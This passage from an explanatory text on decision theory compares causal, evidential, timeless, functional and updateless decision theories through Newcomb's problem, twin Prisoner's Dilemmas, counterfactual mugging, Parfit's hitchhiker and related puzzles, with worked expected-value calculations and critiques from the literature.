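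Before Andy chooses, the diagram already constrains what people should believe. If an onlooker thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take one box, she should also think there is a 60% chance that the box holds a million dollars. The same goes for Andy when he makes a rough guess about his own choice, since he can use the same diagram he would use for anyone else in his position.

Andy first sets abstract Andy to "one box". The simulated Andy then takes one box, the experimenter puts the million in the opaque box, and the 8 a.m. Andy takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Next, Andy sets abstract Andy to "both boxes". The simulated Andy takes both, the experimenter leaves the opaque box empty, and the 8 a.m. Andy takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The calculation therefore returns "one box". The simulated Andy has already done the same calculation and returned the same answer, so the experimenter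 has put in the million.

### Where CDT and TDT cut the diagram

A follower of CDT can draw the same four lines and still get a different answer, because he cuts them somewhere else.

| | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Node that Andy sets | Andy at 8 a.m. | Abstract Andy |
| Arrows he erases | Those into Andy at 8 a.m. | Any into abstract Andy |
| Simulated Andy | Stays the same | Changes to match |
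| Chance of a full box | *p* for both options | 1 for one-boxing, 0 for two-boxing |
| Value of one-boxing | *p* × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT's cut removes the arrow from abstract Andy to the 8 a.m. Andy, so the 8 a.m. Andy can't learn anything about the simulation from what he does. *Decision theory*, a forum post about how to program agents that consider what they could do, explains that a programmer who builds an agent this way has to give it a probability for the Predictor's forecast that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. TDT makes its cut further upstream and keeps the arrows out of abstract Andy, including one that leads to the box.

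A more recent formalism also separates the act from whatever produces it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents Newcomb's problem as an ordinary Bayesian network, as a causal network, and as a "mechanised" network in which the agent's decision rule is a separate variable. A decision rule isn't quite the same as the output of a computation, but with either one in the diagram, one can intervene on the act or on what produces it. The two sides could therefore accept the same diagram and still disagree about which variable an agent should set.

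Yudkowsky thinks that CDT's cut between an action and its causes leads to bad predictions as well as bad choices. Suppose the Predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of its last 100 games, so a follower of CDT puts the probability that it is full at 0.63. She is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. She calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so she presses the button. But the Predictor expected her to take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and she loses the $100.

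A more careful follower of CDT would realise that she was going to take both boxes, lower *p* accordingly, and turn down the bet. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that she then has to know her decision before she makes it. A follower of TDT doesn't need to, because she already uses a different probability that the box is full for each output.

One reader of the forum posts wondered whether TDT assumes its conclusion by stipulating that when the agent alters one instance of the computation, all the others change too. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky replies by returning to the example of the two calculators, where leaving out the shared node leads to bad bets. He would like to see any different diagram that fits the same facts.

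This is a good argument for including the node, but it doesn't show that the decider should intervene there. Bob, who follows CDT, could accept the node and still intervene on his own act when choosing. Yudkowsky himself says that anyone can use timeless diagrams without adopting the timeless decision procedure. The case for intervening there, as TDT does, therefore has to rest on something else, such as how well TDT's followers do.

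### When the Predictor might not be tracking her

Few deciders could be as sure as Andy about how the forecast was made. Yudkowsky handles this uncertainty with what he calls a gating variable, a node that determines which computation the Predictor uses. The node's value determines whether the forecast depends on the player's computation.

Let *q* be the probability that the forecast tracks her computation. Otherwise, the Predictor fills the box with some probability *f*, whatever her reasoning would return. Then:

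$$\text{One-boxing: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)f$$

$$\text{Two-boxing: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)f$$

$$\text{Gain from one-boxing: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000$$

The terms with *f* cancel, so the player doesn't need to know what an untracked Predictor does. Under TDT, she should take one box whenever *q* is greater than 0.001.

| Chance that the forecast tracks her | Expected gain from one-boxing |
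|---|---|
| 1 | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

This fits the earlier finding that a follower of EDT is indifferent when the Predictor's accuracy is 50.05%. A Predictor that tracks the player one time in a thousand and otherwise flips a coin is right 50.05% of the time. If it instead tracks her with probability 0.98, it is right 99% of the time. One-boxing then gains $979,000, the difference between the $990,000 and $11,000 in the standard 99% case.

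But the Predictor's record doesn't settle *q* by itself. Suppose every player so far took one box, and the Predictor was always right. It might have modelled every player, or it might just put a million dollars in every box. Yudkowsky therefore specifies that some players took one box and others took both, and that the Predictor told them apart. Even then, it might have relied on a trait unrelated to their present reasoning.

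An adviser can estimate *q* from the possible links between the forecast and the choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the experimenter ran a good model of the player, and a 95% chance that he relied on old forum posts that the player can no longer affect. Then *q* is 0.05, and one-boxing gains $49,000 in expectation. But she should count only the chance that the experimenter could model the player, did so, and really put up a million dollars based on the result. If a stranger on the street made the offer, *q* might be less than one in a thousand, even if his story was convincing.

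The threshold also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the player. At *q* = 0.002, she gives up a guaranteed $1,000 for a 1 in 500 chance of making a $1,000,000 difference, and someone who needs the $1,000 for rent could reasonably refuse. The threshold is the guaranteed amount divided by the prize, so if the clear box held $100,000, *q* would have to be above 0.1.

A follower of CDT would do almost the same calculation. Yudkowsky describes a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the Predictor has either already made its move or is waiting to see what the player does, each about half the time. If it waits, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. Under CDT, one-boxing therefore gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000, so she takes one box. She uses the probability that her choice causally influences the contents of the box, while a follower of TDT uses the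 probability that the contents depend logically on the choice, whether or not the choice causes them.

Bostrom adds a Meta-Predictor with a perfect record to Newcomb's problem. It announces that either the player will take both boxes and the Predictor will act after she chooses, or she will take one box and the Predictor has already acted. Under CDT, if she expects to take both, she should take one, because her choice will affect what is in the box, but if she expects to take one, she should take both, because the box is already full or empty. TDT avoids this instability because the output "one box" goes with a million dollars and "both" goes with a thousand, whenever the Predictor acts.

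### A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

Nobody has to make a forecast for TDT to differ from CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a player and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The player's own payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
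|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars being in the box. A follower of CDT treats her twin's act as fixed, so she defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each.

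A follower of TDT draws one node for the output of the reasoning she shares with her twin, with arrows to both their acts. If she sets it to "cooperate", they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", they both defect and she gets $1,000. So she cooperates for her own gain, and she needn't care about her twin or expect a later reward for being nice.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against someone similar

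Real opponents aren't exact copies. Let *s* be the probability that the other player's choice follows the same computation as hers, and suppose that otherwise he chooses independently. With these payoffs, the calculation is the same as for the uncertain Predictor. Her expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 1,000,000*s* − 1,000 dollars, so she should cooperate if *s* is above 0.001.

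That threshold is tiny only because the temptation to defect is tiny compared with the benefits of mutual cooperation. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses a game in which two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the other player shares her computation, cooperating gets her 4 more than defecting. If he doesn't, cooperating gets her 1 less, whatever he does. The expected gain from cooperating is 4*s* − (1 − *s*), or 5*s* − 1, so she should cooperate only if *s* is above 0.2.

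A lot therefore depends on what counts as similar. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Two players might likewise share an accent, a school and a taste in music, but none of these similarities would give either of them a reason to cooperate.

The similarity has to be in the reasoning that settles this particular choice. In Yudkowsky's example from the gum case, Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum to get the best result for Mary, and Norman works out the same thing for Norman. If each of them says "I" instead of their own name, they are asking the same question. Someone who knew how both of them reason, but hadn't yet worked out the answer, would learn what Norman will do by watching Mary. Yudkowsky therefore treats them as instances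 of a shared computation.

The other player's differences matter if they could change the answer. The colour of the walls won't change it, but his payoffs or his beliefs about whom he is playing might. If he thinks that his opponent follows CDT, and she thinks that hers follows TDT, they start from different inputs on the point that matters. Acting the same way isn't enough for TDT to recommend cooperating. If he cooperates with everybody on principle, he will match her if she cooperates, but he would have cooperated anyway, so *s* is zero and TDT recommends defecting. It also recommends defecting against somebody who always defects.

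In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky warns that it is hard for a player to break the link between her choice and her opponent's by finding an odd reason to defect that the opponent won't think of. If she deliberately uses random noise to set herself apart, she has a clear reason for doing so, and players like her will find the same reason and do the same. A small group of players who think alike might get away with defecting, since fewer of their opponents would defect along with them. But if every small group reasons this way, together they make up one large group. Yudkowsky calls his own understanding of these cases shaky.

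The commenter's game raises a further problem, because an AI that follows CDT can score higher in it than one that follows TDT. Suppose an experimenter has AIs that follow TDT, and a person submits another AI to play with them. The experimenter's AIs can read its source code, and each is equally likely to face it or another AI that follows TDT. If the submitted AI follows CDT, it will defect. An experimenter's AI can then expect 2.5 from cooperating (half of 5 plus half of 0) and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the CDT AI gets 6. If the person had submitted an AI that follows TDT, all the AIs would have cooperated and the submitted one would have got 5.

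So even a follower of TDT does better by submitting a follower of CDT. Yudkowsky replies that he designed TDT for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides. Here the other players respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs, and he had already listed such cases as an open problem. He also wonders whether the experimenter's AIs might refuse to cooperate with a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. But then each side is trying to settle its strategy before the other does, and he had no account of which goes first. TDT works well against a copy of the agent and against an opponent with a fixed way of responding to the agent's decision, but it doesn't yet cover bargaining between two sophisticated players.

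### Checking the algorithms against each other

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) announced *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a paper on TDT that Alex Altair wrote as a research fellow there. MIRI describes it as more succinct than Yudkowsky's paper and more precise in how it formulates TDT, though Yudkowsky's covers more ground. In the abstract, Altair claims that EDT and CDT both fail systematically when he writes them out as Bayesian networks. The cases discussed so far allow a rough check of this claim.

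In the gum case, let *c* be the probability that the decider carries the CGTA gene. This probability is the same for both outputs because neither can remove the gene. Chewing lowers her risk of death by 10 percentage points if she carries the gene and by 3 if she doesn't, so it lowers her overall risk by 3 + 7*c* points. That is positive for any *c*, so TDT recommends chewing.

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
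|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% Predictor | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Gum, without the tickle defence | Abstain | Chew | Chew |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

TDT gives the answer that leads to the better result for its followers in all three problems, EDT in two, and CDT in one. This supports Altair's claim to an extent. But EDT fails only if we set aside the tickle defence, and CDT fails only if we should judge a theory partly by the predictions made about its followers. Causal decision theorists would say that CDT got all three right and that its followers faced worse options in two of them.

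The theories also lead to the same choice far more often than the table suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and their own theory do so whenever the agent's act causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the world.

### What functional decision theory kept and changed

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the central move of TDT, which is to set the output of the decision process instead of the act. It helps to see the formula next to CDT's, in the notation that Yudkowsky and Soares use:

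$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for her diagram, *x* for what she has observed, *V* for the value of the outcome, and 𝔼 for the expected value. In FDT, the diagram has to include logical dependence as well as causal links. The underlined FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever her decision function returns on those inputs. She can use this variable without knowing its value. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by Stephen Kleene to show that a program can contain an accurate representation of itself, so the self-reference is harmless.

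Ideally, according to *Functional Decision Theory*, FDT would use a more general operator that takes any logical statement, supposes it is true, and updates all the agent's probabilities to match. It isn't clear how to define one, so the paper uses Pearl's intervention and, like TDT, requires somebody to supply the diagram. The paper describes working out such diagrams from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

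Fiona, a hypothetical agent who follows FDT, faces the 99% Predictor. She calculates an expected $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, as she would under EDT, so she takes one box. Fiona can predict her own choice, so before she acts she is already almost certain that the million is there. She still doesn't take the other $1,000 as well, because to evaluate that option she has to suppose that her decision function returned "two boxes", and on that supposition the million is probably not there.

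FDT is simpler than TDT here. In 2010, Yudkowsky put off the full formal version of TDT because he wanted to add some steps related to ratifiability, an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Roughly, a ratifiable choice is one that still looks best to an agent once she knows she has settled on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT doesn't need these steps.

The other main change is in how the agent uses her observations. A follower of CDT updates her probabilities on what she observes before she compares her options. The 2009 formula for TDT also conditions on known facts, except those downstream of the output. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only as an input to the function. What Fiona sees determines which node she sets, since each possible input has its own node for the function's output, but she doesn't rule out the worlds in which she would have seen something else.

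Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. The difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper, but it matters in some dilemmas with several agents.

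## Choosing a policy with updateless decision theory

In the cases so far, the agent decides before she learns how things turned out. The player can't see inside the opaque box, and the prisoner hasn't heard what her twin did. In other cases, the agent learns this first, and what she learns can rule out the outcome that would have made her choice worthwhile. Under UDT, she chooses a policy using her prior beliefs and sticks to it, even after learning that it will cost her money.

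### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described a stark case in a 2009 forum post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. The Predictor, which forum writers usually call Omega, tells someone that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows this is all true. She had never heard of the deal before the toss, and she will never meet the Predictor again.

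Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

$$0.5 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Anybody who had heard about the deal in time would have bound herself to pay. But the coin has landed, and handing over $100 now gets her nothing. Nesov also closes off the thought that other versions of her are collecting the prize in parallel worlds, by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

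Paying the Predictor is harder to defend than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer expects to receive the million, whereas someone who pays knows that nobody will ever receive the $10,000.

TDT doesn't obviously help her. Its formula holds known facts fixed unless they are downstream of the output, and her decision doesn't affect the coin toss. On that reading, she keeps "tails" fixed, finds that paying costs $100 and brings nothing, and refuses. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* instead calls TDT's answer undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the problem keeps recurring, since paying now improves the chance of getting $10,000 next time. CDT also seems to recommend paying in the recurring version, so this argument doesn't settle the single case.

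### Dai's formulation

Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes decision-making from the perspective of a program, which uses the following procedure.

1. The agent is a program with source code S, which it can read. It receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y.
2. It treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it doesn't know which program the world is, it keeps a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on.
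3. It has preferences over how these programs run. Its utility function assigns a value to each list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a complete run of P1, and so on.
4. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each list of histories would be if S returned Y on input X.
5. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

Logical dependence comes in at step 4. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y. The same is true of a program that calls another subroutine, S′, provided that S′ always gives the same output as S. Dai leaves the estimating to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and says that how it should work is an open problem. UDT uses no causal diagram, and a wiki article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes it as closer to EDT than to CDT in how it evaluates consequences. As with TDT's diagrams, though, somebody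 has to write the world-program, and if they enter the forecast as a fixed number, the agent will take both boxes.

Tyrrell McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put the procedure into a formula. *M* is the mathematical intuition, *E* is a list of histories, and *U* is its utility:

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Like an agent that follows FDT, Dai's agent doesn't rule out possibilities that conflict with what it observes. The input X determines which of its outputs it is choosing, but the utility function still covers every program on the list, including those in which it never receives X. The agent can skip a program that doesn't depend on its answer, but only because that program adds the same amount of utility to every option.

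Dai models the mugging as a short program that runs once for heads and once for tails, with an agent that starts with $100. (He swaps the two sides of the coin. The table below follows Nesov.)

| Output on hearing "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the agent pays. The Predictor doesn't need to be perfect. If it forecasts correctly with probability *q*, paying gains $5,000 × (2*q* − 1) and costs $50 in expectation, so any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

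An updateless agent still responds to evidence, though the name can suggest otherwise. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and more accurate predictions score higher. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left in the urn: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers, but the UDT agent reaches them by choosing, in advance, a rule for responding to what it draws. The two differ only when something in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

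### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 procedure chooses the best output for the input the agent has received. Dai had assumed that an agent using it would end up with the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample.

A program runs two copies of the agent, giving one the input "1" and the other the input "2". Each copy must answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total payout.

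For the copy that receives "1", the value of answering A depends on what the other copy does, and the other copy faces the mirror image of the same question. If the first copy assumes that their answers will match, A and B are both worth nothing. If it treats the other's answer as a coin flip, both are worth $10 on average. The options tie either way, and a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in the alphabet, leads both copies to answer A and get nothing.

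Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent choose among complete maps from inputs to outputs. There are four of them here:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for first place, and the alphabetical rule now picks "A on 1, B on 2". The choice of map doesn't use the input, so both copies do the same calculation and settle on the same map. Each then looks up its own entry. In McAllister's notation, with *f* for a map:

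$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The agent finds the map *f*\* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns *f*\*(X).

The original version could solve the problem by starting with a mathematical intuition that the copy with "1" will answer A and the copy with "2" will answer B. Each copy would then find that its expected answer is the best choice. But all the coordination would come from the intuition rather than the decision theory.

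The problem can also arise when the arrangements aren't tied. Suppose "A on 1, B on 2" paid $24 and the reverse still paid $20. If each copy expected the other to follow the $20 arrangement, each would do best by following it too. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 forum post, compares the versions of the agent in different situations to players in a game who share a single utility function but can still get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone.

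### Transparent boxes

In Drescher's variant with two clear boxes, the Predictor fills the second only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. Her four policies work out like this:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Perfect Predictor | 99% Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the second | Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only the second | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
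| Take both | Take only the second | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

For example, with a 99% Predictor, the last policy has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. The second policy is best, by $10, because it collects the $1,000 when the Predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. A UDT agent adopts this policy, so when it sees two full boxes, it leaves the visible $1,000 behind. Dai's original version would do the same, because one-boxing on a full box raises the expected payoff by at least $979,000 whatever the agent would do with an empty one.

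CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. The follower of EDT can see the million, so taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the second box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people agree with this choice.

Under TDT, her choice depends on what she holds fixed. If she treats the visible million as settled, she takes both boxes. But under Yudkowsky's more careful rule, she recomputes the contents of the box because they depend on a forecast of her output. She finds that the box would probably be empty if her reasoning returned "both", so she leaves the $1,000. TDT therefore conditions on the observed coin flip in the mugging but, under the careful rule, not on the observed contents of the box.

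### Parfit's hitchhiker

The transparent boxes strike many people as a trick. The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case has the same structure but feels quite different. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying about it. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

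If his policy is to pay, he has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $10,990. If his policy is not to pay, he has a 99% chance of dying and a 1% chance of a free ride, for an expected loss of $990,000. Under UDT, he therefore keeps his promise to pay, even though he is already safe in the city by then.

A follower of CDT sees nothing to gain by paying at that point, and neither does a follower of EDT, who already knows that he has survived. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A follower of TDT pays if he uses its careful rule, which treats the driver's judgement as depending on what his own reasoning concludes in the city, but not if he simply conditions on having been rescued.

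Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and the arithmetic supports this. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the outcomes for a player who takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. Paying is then worth $990,010 and not paying $11,000, as in the table. They suggest that people feel differently about the two cases because dying is vivid or because cheating a rescuer is wrong, and they distrust intuitions that change with how a problem is presented. But someone who is sure that a rational player would take both visible boxes could use the same equivalence to conclude that the hitchhiker should pay for moral reasons but has no self-interested reason to do so.

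| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, or undefined | Pay |
| Two full boxes | Take both | Take both | Depends on the reading | Take one |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Depends on the reading | Pay |

### Two kinds of influence

The mugging is a harder case for the agent than the other two. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* says a decision has "retrocausal effects" when somebody in the agent's own past acted on a forecast of it, as the driver did, and "acausal effects" when the forecast matters only on a timeline the agent isn't on, as in the mugging. Neither term implies a signal travelling back in time. A hitchhiker who pays is one of the survivors of a type that mostly survives, but a person who pays the mugger loses money even though her type does well on average.

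UDT sometimes recommends refusing to pay, as in a case called XOR Blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. The owner receives a letter from the Predictor, which sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by paying $100. EDT recommends paying once the letter arrives, because paying would then mean that the house has no termites. But an owner whose policy is to pay loses $199 on average, $99 of it to the Predictor, while one whose policy is to ignore the letter loses only the $100 that termites cost on average. Refusing makes the letter rare but doesn't change the chance of termites.

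### Why ignore what one has learned?

Most arguments for UDT's answers start from what the agent would have wanted beforehand. If followers of CDT knew in advance about the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to leaving the $1,000, as they would in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In the transparent version, followers of EDT would do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is therefore rational to behave predictably as if one had made the commitment, even in deals one had no warning of.

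They also appeal to the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, because she could ignore it. Yet a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see into the second box, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. If she looks, she expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look. An agent who always acts as she would have committed to act gains nothing from the blindfold.

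*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives a more everyday example from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. The researcher Scott Garrabrant refuses to say which side he is on, even when he is an innocent villager and the truth would help him. If he answered only when he was innocent, his silence would give him away the rest of the time. He knows his role but plays as though he didn't. Unlike the person who meets the mugger, however, he will play again.

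One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an example that removes the repetition but keeps the argument's appeal. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. A man is out, so his neighbour Bob buys one for him, and it loses. Should he pay Bob back? Most people would say yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others reply that he has a friendship with Bob to look after and might want such favours again. The example also matches counterfactual mugging only if Bob would have withheld the winnings from a man who wouldn't have repaid him.

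In a symmetrical version of the mugging, the Predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it thinks the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent who cares about what she would have done in the other branch always ends up $9,900 ahead, while one who ignores this gets nothing either way. However, an agent who only wants money in the actual world might also pay if she expects to reason the same way on either side. Her paying on heads then goes with her paying on tails, so she collects the prize herself. She has no such reason to pay in the original mugging.

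### Why not ignore it?

The objection is that the person deciding already knows how the coin landed. The policy is a good bet when nobody knows the result, but the $4,950 is an average that includes $10,000 she can't receive. In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a similar complaint about FDT and the transparent boxes. The player can see a million dollars in front of her, yet under FDT this is irrelevant, and her choice depends on what would be there if the theory recommended something else. In the case known as Bomb, the agent can see that following FDT would kill her.

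Raising the stakes of the mugging has the same effect. In one commenter's version, the Predictor offers an enormous benefit to humanity on heads and asks the agent to murder 15 people on tails. A few others said they would commit the murders. One objected that an agent in this position should conclude that she had gone mad, which is sensible but leaves open what she should do if she is sane.

In a 2021 post, Schwarz calls a plan *rationally choosable* if an agent could rationally pick it from a set of whole plans, and *rationally implementable* if, at each point where she has to act, she could rationally do what it specifies. The argument from commitment also needs the premise that every choosable plan is implementable, which its critics can reject. Schwarz shows that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a variant of one of Ahmed's cases. Anyone who accepts the principle will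 count that against CDT. A causal decision theorist can answer, as before, that an early commitment and a late choice have different effects. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce and Burgess accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that a theory's advice shouldn't be to abandon it at the first opportunity.

A defender of paying might try to justify it without asking the agent to ignore anything she has learned. If the Predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, then an agent who hears "tails" can't tell whether she is the real one or the copy, and if she is the copy, her answer determines whether the real agent gets $10,000. But this argument works only if the Predictor runs a full simulation and the copy cares about the person outside. UDT needs neither assumption. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post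 from 2010, describes Dai's core idea with the example of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Until she learns which day it is, she can act as if there were no fact about it and choose what to do on both days together.

Both sides can agree on all the facts in the mugging and still disagree about whether to pay, because they value different things. Dai's agent has preferences over the histories of every program on its list, and its utility function has no term for the branch it turns out to be in. Given those preferences, paying is right because it gives up $100 in one history to gain $10,000 in an equally weighted one. A person who cares only about the world she lives in has different preferences, and the $4,950 expected gain doesn't measure how well she satisfies them.

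### Which prior?

An agent that never revises its prior depends heavily on having a good one. In the mugging, paying is best as long as the prior gives heads a probability above 1 in 101. A fair coin easily meets that condition, but the prior also has to assign probabilities to everything else that could have happened.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise contains Omega with its coin. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of *p* × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. UDT's recommendation therefore depends on which beings the agent thought she might meet.

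Defenders replied that someone who has met Omega has no reason to believe in No-mega as well. But her belief in Omega comes from having met it, and the theory was supposed to leave such evidence out. One commenter argued that if the prior comes from before the meeting, it's hard to see why she should still rely on it, while if it includes everything she now knows, it includes the fact that the coin landed tails, and paying just loses $100. Defenders can partly answer this, because a policy can respond to meeting Omega, as Dai's agent responds to the balls from the urn. Paying is the better policy if the prior makes meeting Omega alone much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega is also watching, so the answer still depends on the prior.

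For a program, the natural moment to take the prior from is when its code was written. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers a program that returns whatever its creator would have entered for input X in a table of the best response to every possible input. It pays the mugger because paying was best by the creator's beliefs when she wrote the code. A person has no such natural moment, since she could take her prior from the minute before the toss, from her eighteenth birthday, or from a state in which she knew nothing, and the theory doesn't specify which.

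The question gets harder when the Predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Paying looks worthwhile only if the agent's prior treats the digit as uncertain, even though she could calculate it. Yet she also needs mathematics to work out what her policies are worth. She therefore has to set aside some of what she has learned from calculation, or she will refuse to pay, but she can't set aside all of it and still choose well.

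Choosing a whole policy also takes a lot of work. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* considers an agent that acts at every step after seeing one of several possible observations. With two observations and two acts, five steps give 31 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so 2³¹ policies, or more than two billion. With ten steps, the number of policies has 308 digits. The post's main objection is that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about how the world responds to each of these policies. Other agents learn about their surroundings as they act, but UDT1.1 has this information in its prior from the start, and nobody explains how it got there. Without some restriction on the possible worlds, no policy is safe, because for each one there is a conceivable world that rewards only that policy and punishes all the others.

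### Doubts among proponents

Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track, as he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* in September 2023. He explains in the comments that UDT looked like a clear advance at first because it seemed to deal with Newcomb's problem, the mugging, cooperation between twins and puzzles like Sleeping Beauty all at once, and nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open.

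Dai calls preferences *indexical* if they refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about what happens to *me*. He says that UDT avoids the difficulties they cause only by assuming that the agent has no such preferences, while humans seem to have many. That makes it unclear whether the theory is advice for people at all. He adds that UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code and treat its resemblance to others as a mathematical question, which people can't do.

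Other problems on Dai's list involve several agents. If each agent gains by committing to a policy before the other has thought things through, both have a reason to commit early, before they know much, and Dai sees no clear way to stop this race. He also discusses again the finding that a lone CDT agent can outscore the TDT or UDT agents around it in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. One reply is that it always benefits you if others wrongly believe that your choice is tied to theirs, and that this is no more an argument for CDT than successful cheating is. Dai worries that a CDT agent in this position would have a good reason not to adopt UDT, which makes it harder to call UDT an improvement.

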